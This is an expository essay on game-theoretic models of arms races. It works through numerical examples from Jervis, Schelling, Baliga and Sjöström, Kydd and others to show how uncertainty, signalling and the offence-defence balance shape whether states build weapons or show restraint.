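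Uncertainty also weakens the threat of retaliation that sustains restraint in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that one side mistakes the other's restraint for building. If retaliation is permanent, restraint will last only 20 years on average, even if neither side cheats. A milder rule, such as building for a few years and then offering restraint again, allows the states to recover from a mistake, but it also weakens the punishment for cheating.

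In his encyclopedia entry, Downs describes the repeated prisoner's dilemma as the model game theorists use most for arms races. One piece of advice they draw from it is that a state should show it will build enough to cancel any advantage its rival would gain, but no more. Downs sees little evidence that every arms race follows this logic, and thinks races with different incentives need different strategies. The advice could do harm in a stag hunt, where even a matching programme may convince a nervous rival that restraint is over.

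### Jervis's four worlds

So far m and d have been given numbers. Jervis attributes their size to two features of military technology and geography.

One is the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack successfully than to defend. If attack has the advantage, a lead is worth more because the state can use it to conquer, and falling behind is more dangerous. Jervis separates two questions. The first, which matters most for arms races, is how much a state has to spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. If 50 cents is enough, each side can answer the other's increase with a smaller one and the build-up dies away, as it does in Richardson's equations when fatigue outweighs reaction. The second is whether a state does better to strike first with the forces it already has, which matters most in a crisis.

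Stronger defences can lead a rival to build more weapons. Downs and colleagues consider a case in which one side's defences make each of the other side's weapons 10 percent less effective. Doing the same damage now takes about 10 percent more weapons and costs about 10 percent more, so the other side may settle for less. If it aims for 10 percent less damage, it needs the same number of weapons as before, but if it cuts its aim by less than that, it builds more.

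Jervis's other variable is whether offensive weapons differ from defensive ones. If they do, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone, and peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy. They also get some warning when a neighbour starts buying offensive weapons. Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars argued about whether the two kinds could be told apart. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought that it depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some weapons clearly belonged to one kind or the other, even if no precise line could be drawn. Jervis largely agrees with Simon. Fortresses, for example, cannot be used to invade another country, though they can free an army to invade elsewhere.

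Combining the two variables gives four worlds, and Jervis described a nuclear version of each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Doubly dangerous. Nuclear version: both sides rely on vulnerable weapons aimed at each other's | A security dilemma, but both sides can be safe at once. Nuclear version: well-protected land-based missiles with one warhead each |
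| Offensive and defensive forces differ | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Nuclear version: missiles on submarines that the other side can hunt down | Doubly stable. Nuclear version: missiles on submarines that the other side cannot find |

No one can reliably stop a nuclear attack, but a state that can retaliate can deter one. Jervis therefore treats secure retaliation as equivalent to a defensive advantage. He also considered it cheap, putting the cost of deterring a direct attack on the United States at less than one percent of national output. By the same logic, a system that protects cities is offensive, because a government whose cities are safe could attack without fearing retaliation.

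The weapons the superpowers deployed determined which world they lived in. If each missile carries only one warhead, an attacker has to use more than one missile to destroy one of its rival's, so attacking first is unattractive. A missile with ten separately aimed warheads can threaten five others even if it takes two warheads to destroy each. Jervis thought relying on such missiles could bring back the doubly dangerous world. Land-based missiles also make intentions hard to read, because a state might want many of them either to survive an attack or to carry one out.

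Submarines avoid both problems. Submarine missiles are not much use for finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so each government can decide how many it needs without counting its rival's. In the payoff table, this pushes both m and d below c. A state that wanted to show it had no plans to attack could also avoid developing ways to hunt missile submarines. Jervis admits, however, that it would want some research to know whether its own submarines were safe, and that navies hunt other submarines for ordinary reasons.

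The argument depends on both governments believing that the ability to retaliate is all they need. Jervis considers two reasons they might not. Allies and rivals may treat the number of warheads as a measure of power and will, so a state with fewer loses influence even though its deterrent is safe. And if a nuclear war could stay limited, the side with more weapons might wear the other down in a slow exchange of strikes. Either belief puts d back above c. He replies that both ideas get much of their force from American strategists repeating them, and that the United States could weaken them by calling them nonsense. His reply seems more convincing about allies than about Soviet planners, whose own doctrine stressed the ability to fight a nuclear war.

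Soviet warhead numbers kept rising for eight years after Jervis published the article in 1978. In his model, if both sides could already retaliate, a Soviet government that wanted only to deter an attack had no military reason for this increase. Either Soviet leaders doubted that enough of their forces would survive, or they wanted the extra warheads for something other than retaliation. The payoff table fits both explanations because m and d stand for whatever leaders believed a lead was worth. Only evidence about those beliefs can show which game they thought they were in.

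## How a small doubt about the opponent can make everyone build

The stag hunt does not explain why a state would suspect its rival of building when both governments know that they both like mutual restraint best. Jervis concluded that spirals of fear happen partly because governments do not understand their situation. Other theorists have tried to show that governments could build even if they understood it perfectly.

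The economist Thomas Schelling wrote *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side came to fear the other's fear. In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to think so, and so on.

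Schelling's first attempt to get this result from rational players failed. In the model, from his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (reissued as Schelling, 1980), each player prefers peace but has some known probability of attacking anyway, through irrationality or by mistake. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being the victim −0.5. With these payoffs, a player does better to wait as long as the other's probability of attacking is below 0.5. The danger never builds up gradually. If both probabilities are 0.2, each player can see that 0.2 is too low to make the other strike first, so the danger stays at 0.2. If either is 0.8, both players attack at once.

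A small doubt builds up if the players are nervous and each becomes more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. But then they are reacting rather than choosing, much like the states in Richardson's equations. Schelling also noticed that a group deciding by vote could behave in this gradual way, because its members would have different thresholds for attacking. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the multiplier comes from a similar variety in the kinds of government a state might be facing.

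### Costs the rival cannot see

In their game, as before, building costs c, a lead is worth m and falling behind costs d. But each state now has its own c, called its type, which its rival cannot see. This cost includes money and anything else that affects a government's willingness to arm, such as the prestige of nuclear weapons or other spending priorities. Each state's cost is drawn independently from the same distribution, and F(c) is the probability that it is no higher than c. The highest possible cost is below d, so every type would rather build than hold back while its rival builds.

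Building is a dominant strategy for any type whose cost is below m, and such types are rare if m is small. All other types like mutual restraint best.

If p is the chance that the rival builds, a state builds when

c ≤ (1 − p)m + pd

The right-hand side is the value of building before subtracting its cost. Building gives a state a lead if the rival refrains and avoids a loss if the rival builds. This value is the same for every type, because a state can't infer anything about its rival's cost from its own. So there is always a cut-off cost below which every type builds and above which every type refrains.

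Suppose that d is 10, m is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 9. Types below 1 will build regardless, and they make up one ninth of the total. Every state knows this, so every state puts p at one ninth or more, and at that level building is worth at least 8/9 + 10/9 = 2. Types with costs between 1 and 2 will therefore build as well. But then p is at least two ninths, building is worth at least 3, and the types between 2 and 3 join in. In general, if everyone below c builds, the new cut-off is

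(1 − c/9) × 1 + (c/9) × 10 = 1 + c

Each round of reasoning raises the cut-off by 1. After nine rounds, counting the types for which building is dominant as the first, every type builds. Even a state with a cost of 8.5 builds, and it gets a payoff of −8.5 when it could have had 0.

Making dominant types rarer slows this process but does not stop it. If m is 0.1, only about 1 percent of types are dominant. The new cut-off is then 0.1 + 1.1c, so the steps start small and get larger, and everyone builds after 25 rounds.

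The process can stop if few states have low building costs. Suppose m is 1 again but F(c) is (c/9)², so most states have high costs. A cut-off of c then leads to a new cut-off of 1 + c²/9, and the sequence runs 1, 1.11, 1.14 and so on, settling near 1.15.

| Round | Building: m = 1, even spread | Building: m = 0.1, even spread | Building: m = 1, cheap types scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
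| 2 | 22% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 56% | 6.8% | 1.6% |
| 10 | all | 18% | 1.6% |
| 20 | all | 64% | 1.6% |
| 25 | all | all | 1.6% |

The last two columns start with almost the same share of dominant types, but in one everyone ends up building and in the other hardly anyone does. The outcome depends on how many types are only slightly less willing to build than the dominant ones, and how many are slightly less willing than those.

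### The multiplier condition

Baliga and Sjöström express this as a condition on the distribution of costs:

F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c

A state with cost c that expects only lower-cost types to build faces an expected loss of F(c)d from refraining, where F(c) is the chance that its rival is one of those types. If that loss is at least as large as c, the state builds, because building also offers a chance of gaining a lead. When this is true of every type, building spreads to all of them. If costs are evenly spread, a state whose cost is 2 has a 22 percent chance of meeting a lower-cost type, so its expected loss is 2.2 and it builds. If low-cost types are scarce, the chance is 5 percent and the expected loss about 0.5, so the state does not build.

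Their first theorem shows that if the multiplier condition holds, every type builds in the only equilibrium for any m above zero, however small. If the condition fails and m is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some types refrain.

The proof of the first part starts by supposing that some types do refrain. A state refrains only if it thinks its rival might, so both states must have cut-offs below the highest cost. Call the lower cut-off c₁ and the other c₂. A type exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between building and refraining, which means that

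c₁ = (1 − F(c₂))m + F(c₂)d

Because F(c₂) is at least as large as F(c₁) and d is larger than m, the right-hand side is at least (1 − F(c₁))m + F(c₁)d, which is more than F(c₁)d. So c₁ is greater than F(c₁)d, which contradicts the multiplier condition.

When the condition fails, restraint is possible but not guaranteed. In the example where low-cost types are rare, it is still an equilibrium for every state to build, because any state that is sure its rival will build does better to build too. If each state puts the chance of the other building above about 76 percent, the same rounds of reasoning raise the cut-off to 9 instead of lowering it to 1.15.

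### What talk can do

Governments can talk before they build. An arms control treaty that no court can enforce is what game theorists call cheap talk, messages that cost nothing to send and bind no one. Talk looks useless here because every type wants its rival to refrain, whatever it plans to do itself, and so has a motive to sound peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that the obvious arrangement, in which states with low costs say "hawk" and states with high costs say "dove", still ends with everyone building.

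In the arrangement that works, the normal types, which have high costs and are the great majority, say "dove". So do the very tough types, which have the lowest costs and include all the dominant ones. Only the fairly tough types in between say "hawk". If both states say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", normal types don't build and very tough types do.

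Each type has a reason to send the message it does. A normal type would get into more races by saying "hawk". A very tough type wants its rival to suspect nothing. A fairly tough type mainly wants to match its rival, since it minds building less than a normal type does but doesn't want to build alone. If it says "hawk", it will usually have to build, but it will never be left without new weapons when its rival builds.

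Talk stops the contagion by creating a gap in the range of costs among states that say "dove". When m is 0.1 and costs are spread evenly from 0 to 9, the fairly tough types have costs between about 1.79 and 2.17. After both states say "dove", each puts the chance that the other is very tough at about 21 percent, which is enough to make any type with a cost below 2.15 build. But no type with a cost between 1.79 and 2.15 says "dove", so this doubt doesn't lead any additional types to build.

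The table gives the outcomes for this example, calculated from Baliga and Sjöström's equations. Without talk, both states would build every time.

| Value of a lead (m) | Dominant types | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 58% | 30% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 0.11% | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.011% | 93% | 6% | 1% |

Their second theorem is that a small enough m can bring the probability of building as close to zero as one likes. The table suggests that m may have to be very small. At m = 1, where 11 percent of types are dominant, this equilibrium does not exist.

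The column for one state building alone shows the drawback of this arrangement, which is that very tough states take advantage of normal ones. No cheap-talk equilibrium that avoids a certain race can prevent this, because a dominant type will never reveal itself. A normal state accepts the risk because the alternative is a certain race. The arrangement also depends on the states expecting the messages to be used this way. They could instead ignore the messages, in which case everyone builds as before.

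Baliga and Sjöström find historical examples of all three kinds of behaviour. In their reading, Britain was a sincere dove when Churchill proposed a pause in battleship building for 1913, and Germany responded as a hawk. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval agreement limiting his fleet to 35 percent of Britain's. They count Reagan as a hawk who later reached successful arms control agreements, but his case fits the model only loosely, because a hawk in the model achieves restraint only with another hawk.

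None of this can work in a prisoner's dilemma, because building is dominant for every type and no message can change what anyone does. No type cares about matching its rival, so none would accept the disadvantage of saying "hawk". Messages are equally ineffective when the decision is whether to attack and striking first brings a large enough advantage.

### How much the contagion needs

Each state in this model is nearly certain that its rival is not a dominant type, but it has very little idea how costly its rival finds building. If instead 99 percent of types have costs between 4 and 5, and the other 1 percent are spread evenly below 4, then with m at 1 and d at 10 the contagion stops almost at once, with about a quarter of one percent building. Two governments with a fairly good idea of each other's costs should be safe from the contagion, even if neither can rule out that the other is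 a dominant type.

The uncertainty must also be mutual. In the first example, suppose one state's cost becomes public and turns out to be above 2, as it would 78 percent of the time. That state can refrain from building, because the chance that its rival is a dominant type is too small to justify it. The rival can see this, so it also refrains unless it is a dominant type. On this account, one government could stop the spiral by disclosing its own cost, even if the other did not. But it would have to reveal the political as well as the financial cost of building, which is hard to demonstrate.

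The independence of the two states' costs matters because it makes a peaceful state as suspicious as an aggressive one. Baliga and Sjöström defend assuming it by arguing that prestige, domestic politics and access to nuclear materials differ from country to country. If the two costs were nearly equal, a state with a high cost would expect its rival to have one too. Suppose each state thought its rival equally likely to have a slightly lower or a slightly higher cost than its own. At any cut-off, p would then be one half, building would be worth 5.5, and states with costs above 5.5 could refrain.

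The result also requires that no type would rather fall behind than build. Balsgaard (2016), in *Arms Races and War*, allows for types that would and calls them pacifist. If costs in the example run up to 12 instead of 9, one type in six is pacifist. With m at 0.1, the share of types that build then drops from 100 percent to under 5 percent. A fairly modest change in what states believe is possible can therefore undo the result.

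The argument also requires a lot of reasoning. With m at 0.1, a government with a middling cost has to follow it through nearly 20 rounds before it sees a reason to build, and has to believe that its rival has followed it almost as far. If both stop after four rounds, only about 5 percent of types build, compared with 44 percent when m is 1. The argument is therefore weakest when dominant types are very rare, which is also when it is most striking. A government might instead learn from experience that rivals tend to build, but its doubt would then no longer be small.

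### Doubt about the military balance

Two states might know each other's intentions and still be unsure whether attack or defence has the advantage. Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model this doubt in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*. If attack has the advantage, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if defence has it, they are in a stag hunt. Each state gets its own estimate of the offence-defence balance, which may be very accurate but can differ slightly from the other's.

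They find that neither state ever cooperates, however good the news about the balance. The earlier stag hunt illustrates the reasoning. There, c was 3, m was 1, d was 10, and a state built if it thought the chance of its rival building was at least 2/9. Suppose states refrain whenever their estimate is above some level. A state whose estimate is exactly at that level thinks its rival's estimate is as likely to be below it as above it, and the rival builds if its estimate is below. A chance of one half is well over 2/9, so this state builds too. The level must therefore be higher, but the same argument applies at any higher level, so there is no estimate at which restraint is safe.

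A state with a good estimate is certain that the game is a stag hunt. With a better estimate, it is also certain that its rival is certain of this, and with a still better one, it is certain that its rival is certain that it is certain. Restraint would require this chain to continue forever, and no estimate of finite precision is good enough for that. Acharya and Ramsay treat the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their counterparts see them, not as a literal account of how leaders think.

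Talk does much less to produce cooperation here than in Baliga and Sjöström's model. Acharya and Ramsay show that in some versions of their game it never produces cooperation if only one state can speak. If both can speak but each has only two possible messages, they prove the same for cases in which building alone is only slightly worse than mutual restraint. That proof does not cover the stag hunt above, and they acknowledge that they have no general result. Talk helps more in the earlier model because states there differ in their private costs. Some therefore care more than others about matching their rival, which makes different types willing to send different messages. In Acharya and Ramsay's game, states differ only in their estimates of the same facts, so all types have much the same motive to deceive.

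The pessimistic conclusion assumes that payoffs stay the same however strong the defence becomes. That seems doubtful, because a strong defence should make falling behind less dangerous. In the example, if d drops below 5, a state builds only if it thinks the chance of its rival building is more than even, and the argument no longer holds. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions suit the period before the First World War but not the period before the Second, when the doubt was about what Germany wanted.

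### Whether more weapons calm the fear

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, apply the same kind of reasoning to a decision to attack. Two armed groups choose in each period whether to stay at peace, and what peace is worth varies. If both know its value exactly, peace can last as long as it is worth more than a surprise attack. If each has even slightly different information, neither can be quite sure what the other will do, and the condition becomes stricter. For two equally armed groups it is

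(A − V) + (W − S) < 0

where V is the value of lasting peace, A of a surprise attack, W of a war that both start at once and S of being the victim. They call the first bracket the predatory motive and the second the pre-emptive one. Only the second involves fear.

More weapons can move the two brackets in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 100, A is 80, W is 40 and S is 10. The sum is −20 + 30 = 10, so peace fails, although it could last if both sides had exactly the same information. Now suppose both sides acquire weapons that make war worse, especially for the victim of a surprise attack, so that A falls to 70, W to 30 and S to −15. Attacking a peaceful neighbour becomes less attractive, but the sum rises to 15 because being caught unprepared is much worse. If the weapons become so destructive that every kind of war is worth about −1,000, the second bracket disappears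 because it hardly matters who strikes first, and peace is secure.

Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that nuclear weapons will typically deter while guns may destabilise. This follows from their assumption that states with very large arsenals gain little by striking first. Weapons that could destroy most of a rival's missiles on the ground would break that assumption, so for nuclear powers the conclusion seems to depend more on second-strike capability than on destructive power. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) makes a related distinction. When conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, a state that expects its rival to be aggressive has more reason to be aggressive itself. Otherwise, it has more reason to back down, as in the game of chicken.

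Unequal arsenals can also help keep the peace. The stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one, though the weaker side still needs enough weapons to make it a poor target. A weaker state that tries to catch up might therefore make war more likely, even if it only wants safety. The model takes the arsenals as given, so it shows how a build-up could increase fear but not why either side would begin one.

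### When the game goes on

In the models so far, states that decide whether to build do so only once. Balsgaard repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game indefinitely, with pacifist types included, and finds that fear can then discourage building, because a state that builds may provoke a rival that would otherwise have held back. In the equilibrium Balsgaard describes, states refrain until one builds, after which every type except the pacifists builds forever. This equilibrium requires a discount factor above one half.

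If d is 10, m is 1 and costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 12, a third of all types build when the game is played once, but only about 2 percent build in the first period when it is repeated with a discount factor of 0.9. Those who build in the repeated game are all dominant types. Nearly three quarters of dominant types refrain, because the gain from a temporary lead would not make up for the losses from a permanent race.

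In the repeated game, having more pacifists increases building. If d falls from 10 to 8, the share of pacifist types doubles to a third. Building in the single game then drops from 33 to 20 percent, because states have less to fear. In the repeated game it rises from 2.3 to 3.7 percent, because an aggressive state is more likely to meet a rival that will never respond. Balsgaard takes this as a warning against renouncing nuclear weapons unconditionally, though the rise in this example is small.

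Balsgaard also offers the model as an explanation for why only nine states had nuclear weapons by 2015, when forecasters in the 1960s had expected 15 to 25 by the end of the 1970s. The model may explain part of this, but treaties and domestic politics could have produced the same number, and the model gives no way to distinguish between these explanations. It also assumes that each state correctly sees what the other has done. According to *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2024), a survey of such models, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict.

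Repetition also changes what a race would reveal about the states. When the game is played once and there are no pacifists, every type builds, so a government learns nothing from seeing its rival build. In Balsgaard's equilibrium of the repeated game, only a state that would like a lead for its own sake builds first, so a government that saw its rival build first would have reason to think its rival was such a state.

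## What a build-up tells the opponent about intentions

Real governments seldom get evidence as clear as a first build-up is in Balsgaard's repeated game, because a frightened state might also build first. Jervis (1988) observed in *War and Misperception* that much of the American debate about the Soviet Union was about how Soviet leaders would respond to firm or conciliatory policies.

### Two opposite mistakes

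In the spiral model, arms races arise between states that want only security but misjudge or distrust each other. One state arms out of fear, the other takes the new weapons as a sign of aggression and arms in reply, and the first takes the reply as proof that it was right to be afraid. In the deterrence model, arms races arise from a real conflict of aims. A state that holds back looks weak, so its rival demands more and may later ignore its sincere warnings. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, conciliation is the right policy under the spiral model and firmness is right under the deterrence model, but either can make matters worse if the government has chosen the wrong model.

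Jervis thinks spiral and deterrence theorists disagree less about how conflict works than about what a particular rival wants. Someone could accept the spiral model for Britain and Germany before 1914 and the deterrence model for Hitler, and still have to decide which case the Soviet Union resembled.

Glaser (1992) points out in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the deterrence model also assumes the rival is highly expansionist and understands that the state it faces is not. This matters for arms races because new missiles cannot frighten a rival that knows this. Richard Perle, a former US assistant secretary of defence, relied on something like this assumption when he argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build. If the Soviets were aggressive, it would need the weapons, and if they were not, it would only have wasted money. The spiral model adds a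 third possibility, that the weapons alarm a previously peaceful Soviet Union.

Glaser also argues that both models overlook states that are greedy and insecure at once. Firmness may frighten such a state into arming, while concessions may tempt it to ask for more.

An observer cannot tell which model applies by watching hostility grow step by step. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly serious threats through the 1930s, but Jervis thinks these threats mostly revealed an existing conflict. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept it.

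A spiral need not involve a mistake either. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* describes states that know their weapons threaten others and will provoke a response, but see no other way to be safe. It is less obvious whether a government that makes no mistakes should also think worse of its rival for building weapons. By Glaser's reasoning, it should do so only if the build-up gives it new information.

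### Why a rational state grows more suspicious

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) shows that it can be. In his model, each of two states is either greedy or a security seeker, which wants only to be safe. Each privately collects imperfect intelligence about the other, which leaves it either trusting or fearful. Neither state therefore knows what its rival wants or what its rival believes about it. Both states decide whether to build and whether to attack, and after seeing what the other has done they can decide again whether to attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

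In the equilibrium that produces a spiral, greedy states and fearful security seekers both build, and only trusting security seekers refrain. A build-up therefore gives the opponent evidence that a state is greedy, but doesn't prove it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of states are greedy and that intelligence is wrong 20 percent of the time. A security seeker knows it is harmless, so it sees only a 20 percent chance that its rival has received a false alarm about it. A greedy rival would certainly build, while a security-seeking one would build only after a false alarm. Seeing the rival build therefore raises the odds that it is greedy fivefold.

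| What a security seeker's intelligence suggested | Chance the rival is greedy, at first | After the rival builds | After the rival refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is a security seeker | 10% | 35% | 0% |
| The rival is greedy | 63% | 90% | 0% |

Two security seekers that both receive false alarms will both build, and each will end up 90 percent sure that the other is greedy, even though neither has reasoned badly.

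This inference resembles a bias that Jervis describes. Leaders who know that they mean no harm tend to assume that others know it too, so they see no innocent reason for others to take precautions. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said China would not intervene to defend itself because it understood that the United States was no threat. China did intervene. Kydd's states reach a milder version of Acheson's conclusion without his apparent certainty about what the other side believes. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* notes that a spiral requires only that the rival think the state that built up might have felt safe.

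A greedy state learns much less from the same build-up. It expects its rival's intelligence services to have discovered that it is greedy, so it estimates an 80 percent chance that even a security seeker would build against it. The build-up therefore raises its odds that the rival is greedy by only a quarter.

A build-up should make a rival more afraid only if some security-seeking states would have chosen not to build. Once doubt has spread to every type of state, all the security seekers build. Even when some would refrain, a build-up gives the rival little information if it knows that the state has just been frightened. A government that must build can limit the damage by showing convincingly that it is afraid, though few governments like to do that.

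Few races in the example are tragic misunderstandings. Both states build in about 45 percent of pairings, and only 4 percent of those pairings consist of two security seekers. An observer who knows only that both states are building should raise the estimated chance that each state is greedy from 30 to 58 percent. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Kydd draws the same general conclusion, that trustworthy states may enter conflicts but that a conflict should make us think worse of the states in it. He applies this to the Cold War and argues that most of the mistrust was justified because the Soviet Union was not trustworthy.

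That doesn't follow from the model alone, because the result depends heavily on how common greedy states are. If only 10 percent of states are greedy and they behave as before, 17 percent of the races are between two security seekers.

### Who can afford not to build

Kydd also finds conditions under which even a fearful security seeker chooses not to build up, so that its rival feels safer. Weak states and states that would lose a great deal in an arms race or war are the most likely to do this. Presumably, states with more to lose from a race or war gain more by reassuring a rival, while extra weapons would give a weak state little protection.

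Claiming to be peaceful does not have the same effect. In an interview with a British newspaper in 1907, the German kaiser claimed he was building his navy for use against Japan. Kydd calls the claim preposterous and says it made relations with Britain worse. A concession with no military value is not much better than talk, because an aggressive state would make it too. Kydd concludes that a reassuring act has to carry a moderate risk.

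### Restraint as a costly signal

A costly signal is an act that an aggressive state would find more expensive than a peaceful one, and which therefore reveals intentions. Kydd worked out how restraint can serve as one in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and again in his 2005 book. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out his game with these payoffs:

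| | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 2 | 1 |
| The state builds alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both build | 0 | 0 |
| The state refrains alone | −1 | −1 |

A security seeker has stag hunt preferences, and a greedy state has prisoner's dilemma preferences. A state's trust, t, is the probability it assigns to its rival being a security seeker.

If the game lasts one round, a greedy state builds. If a security seeker expects other security seekers to refrain, refraining gives it 2 with probability t and −1 otherwise, for an average of 3t − 1. Building gives it 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, for an average of t. Refraining is at least as good when 3t − 1 ≥ t, that is, when trust t is at least one half.

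Suppose that the states play twice, and that the first round matters α times as much as the second. The first round might concern a freeze on one kind of missile, and the second a treaty covering all missiles. Suppose also that each state takes first-round restraint as proof that its rival is a security seeker, and building as proof that the rival is greedy.

Refraining in the first round lowers a greedy state's payoff by α. It gets 1 instead of 2 if the rival refrains and −1 instead of 0 if the rival builds, so it loses one unit, weighted by α, either way. A security seeker gains a unit by refraining if the rival also refrains, which happens with probability t, and loses a unit if the rival builds. Its expected loss is therefore α(1 − t) − αt, or α(1 − 2t), which is smaller than the greedy state's loss.

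Restraint in the first round brings a security seeker and a greedy state the same expected reward, 2t. With probability t the rival is a security seeker, which will refrain in the second round only if it has seen restraint in the first. The rival's restraint in the second round is worth 2 to a security seeker, which also refrains, and 2 to a greedy state, which takes advantage of it.

Restraint separates the two types if the reward covers the security seeker's cost but not the greedy state's. When trust is below one half, this requires

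2t ≤ α ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t)

If trust is one third, the reward is about 0.67, and the first round has to matter between two thirds and two times as much as the second.

| First-round stakes (α) | Cost to a greedy state | Cost to a security seeker | Who would refrain for a reward of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.07 | Both types |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | Only security seekers |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | Neither type |

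When the stakes are too low, greedy states are willing to pose as peaceful, so restraint no longer proves that a state is peaceful. If trust is also low, Yoder and Haynes describe an equilibrium in which greedy states sometimes refrain from building and security seekers sometimes respond with trust. If trust is high and the stakes are low, both types refrain in the first round and greedy states build in the second. If trust is low and the stakes are too high, both types build in both rounds.

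A security seeker that signals its intentions by refraining from a build-up takes a risk, because its rival may build up anyway. If the rival also refrains, the security seeker is better off straight away. Kydd's central result is that reassurance works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

That condition can fail if security seekers suffer more than greedy states when they refrain alone. The payoffs above assume that both types suffer equally. Suppose instead that a security seeker's payoff from refraining alone is −3, perhaps because a peaceful government has neglected its defences. It then expects to lose α(3 − 4t) by refraining in the first round, which is more than a greedy state expects to lose whenever trust is below one half. In that range, no level of stakes will separate the two types, so two security seekers that begin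 with little trust cannot reassure each other this way.

### Racing as a test of endurance

American hawks had a different objection to restraint. They suspected that a state that stopped building would appear to lack money or will. Kydd modeled this view in 2000, treating an arms race as a test of which side can bear the expense.

A hypothetical example shows why two states might need such a test. Suppose superiority is worth 100 to whichever side wins the race, and racing to the end costs each side 20. A state that thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning expects 80 − 20 = 60, so it will sign only a treaty that gives it at least 60. If its rival is equally confident, they want 120 between them, more than the 100 available, so no treaty can satisfy both.

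After some years of racing, one side's economy is visibly struggling, and both sides agree that its rival has an 80 percent chance of winning. The stronger side still wants 60, but the weaker side now expects 20 − 20 = 0 from racing on and will accept almost any deal. A treaty becomes possible, but an equal split of 50 each would still fail because the stronger side wants more.

On this view, arms control tends to come late and formalize the result of the race. Expensive races are easier to stop. If racing cost each side 35, even two confident rivals would each settle for 45, so they could agree on equal terms at the start. Counting missiles more accurately would not help much, because the rivals disagree about who can keep paying for them.

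Neither state in this example fears the other, so the example belongs with the deterrence model. It also creates a problem for reassurance. In Kydd's 1997 model, the states most likely to refrain from building include those for which racing is very costly. Some rivals can take their restraint as a sign of peaceful aims, but a hawk would see it as exhaustion and think that one more push might win.

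### Whether intentions can be known well enough

Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, hold that states can almost never be confident of each other's intentions and must assume the worst. They argue that restraint is too dangerous for a vulnerable state, even one that only seeks security, while a safe state gives up so little by showing restraint that greedy states will do the same as they wait for a better opportunity. In their view, restraint can reassure an opponent only under conditions between these two, which hardly ever occur.

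Kydd replies that a suitable level of stakes always exists. Two security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", in a passage quoted by Yoder and Haynes. This is correct in his game, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow when trust is low. With trust at 10 percent, α has to lie between 0.2 and 0.25. With trust at 1 percent, it has to lie between 0.02 and 0.0204, and no government can judge the importance of a treaty that precisely. The objection therefore fails logically but keeps much of its practical force between bitter rivals.

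The advice to assume the worst is a separate, weaker claim. A security seeker with 60 percent trust expects 0.8 from refraining in a single round and 0.6 from building, so it would be wrong to act as though the rival were certainly greedy. But this depends on the payoff from refraining while the rival builds. If it were −100 instead of −1, the state would need about 99 percent trust to refrain, and assuming the worst would be close to the right policy. For nuclear powers, secure retaliation therefore matters more than knowing a rival's motives, because a state that can always retaliate loses less if it misjudges them.

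Acharya and Ramsay argue that their model supports offensive realism because slight doubts about the military balance rule out cooperation in it. Yoder and Haynes reply that the model allows only cheap talk, so it does not address the argument about costly signals. They think offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but might still describe real leaders, which is why they tested Kydd's game in a laboratory. Jervis's examples give some reason to think it describes real leaders. A costly signal achieves nothing if the receiver explains it away, and John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, saw a threatening motive in Khrushchev's arms cuts of the mid-1950s.

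Other critics accept the logic of costly signals but think its supporters underestimate the difficulty of using them. *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* argues that defensive realists, who believe states can reveal their motives by changing their military posture, have given an incomplete account of what constrains those states. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, identifies several obstacles that models of reassurance tend to assume away. A rising state may cooperate only because it is still weak, so its restraint today is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. The available signals often leave even an honest state more vulnerable, so some honest states do not send them. The receiver also may not know which issue a concession concerns. A state that gives up missiles might have lost interest in one region but kept its aims in the region its rival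 cares about.

Yoder concludes that states find it systematically harder to convince a rival that their aims are peaceful than that they are ready to fight. For example, as a rising state grows stronger, its threats become more believable and its reassurances less so. If he is right, a government that tries to be both firm and reassuring will probably convey only its firmness.

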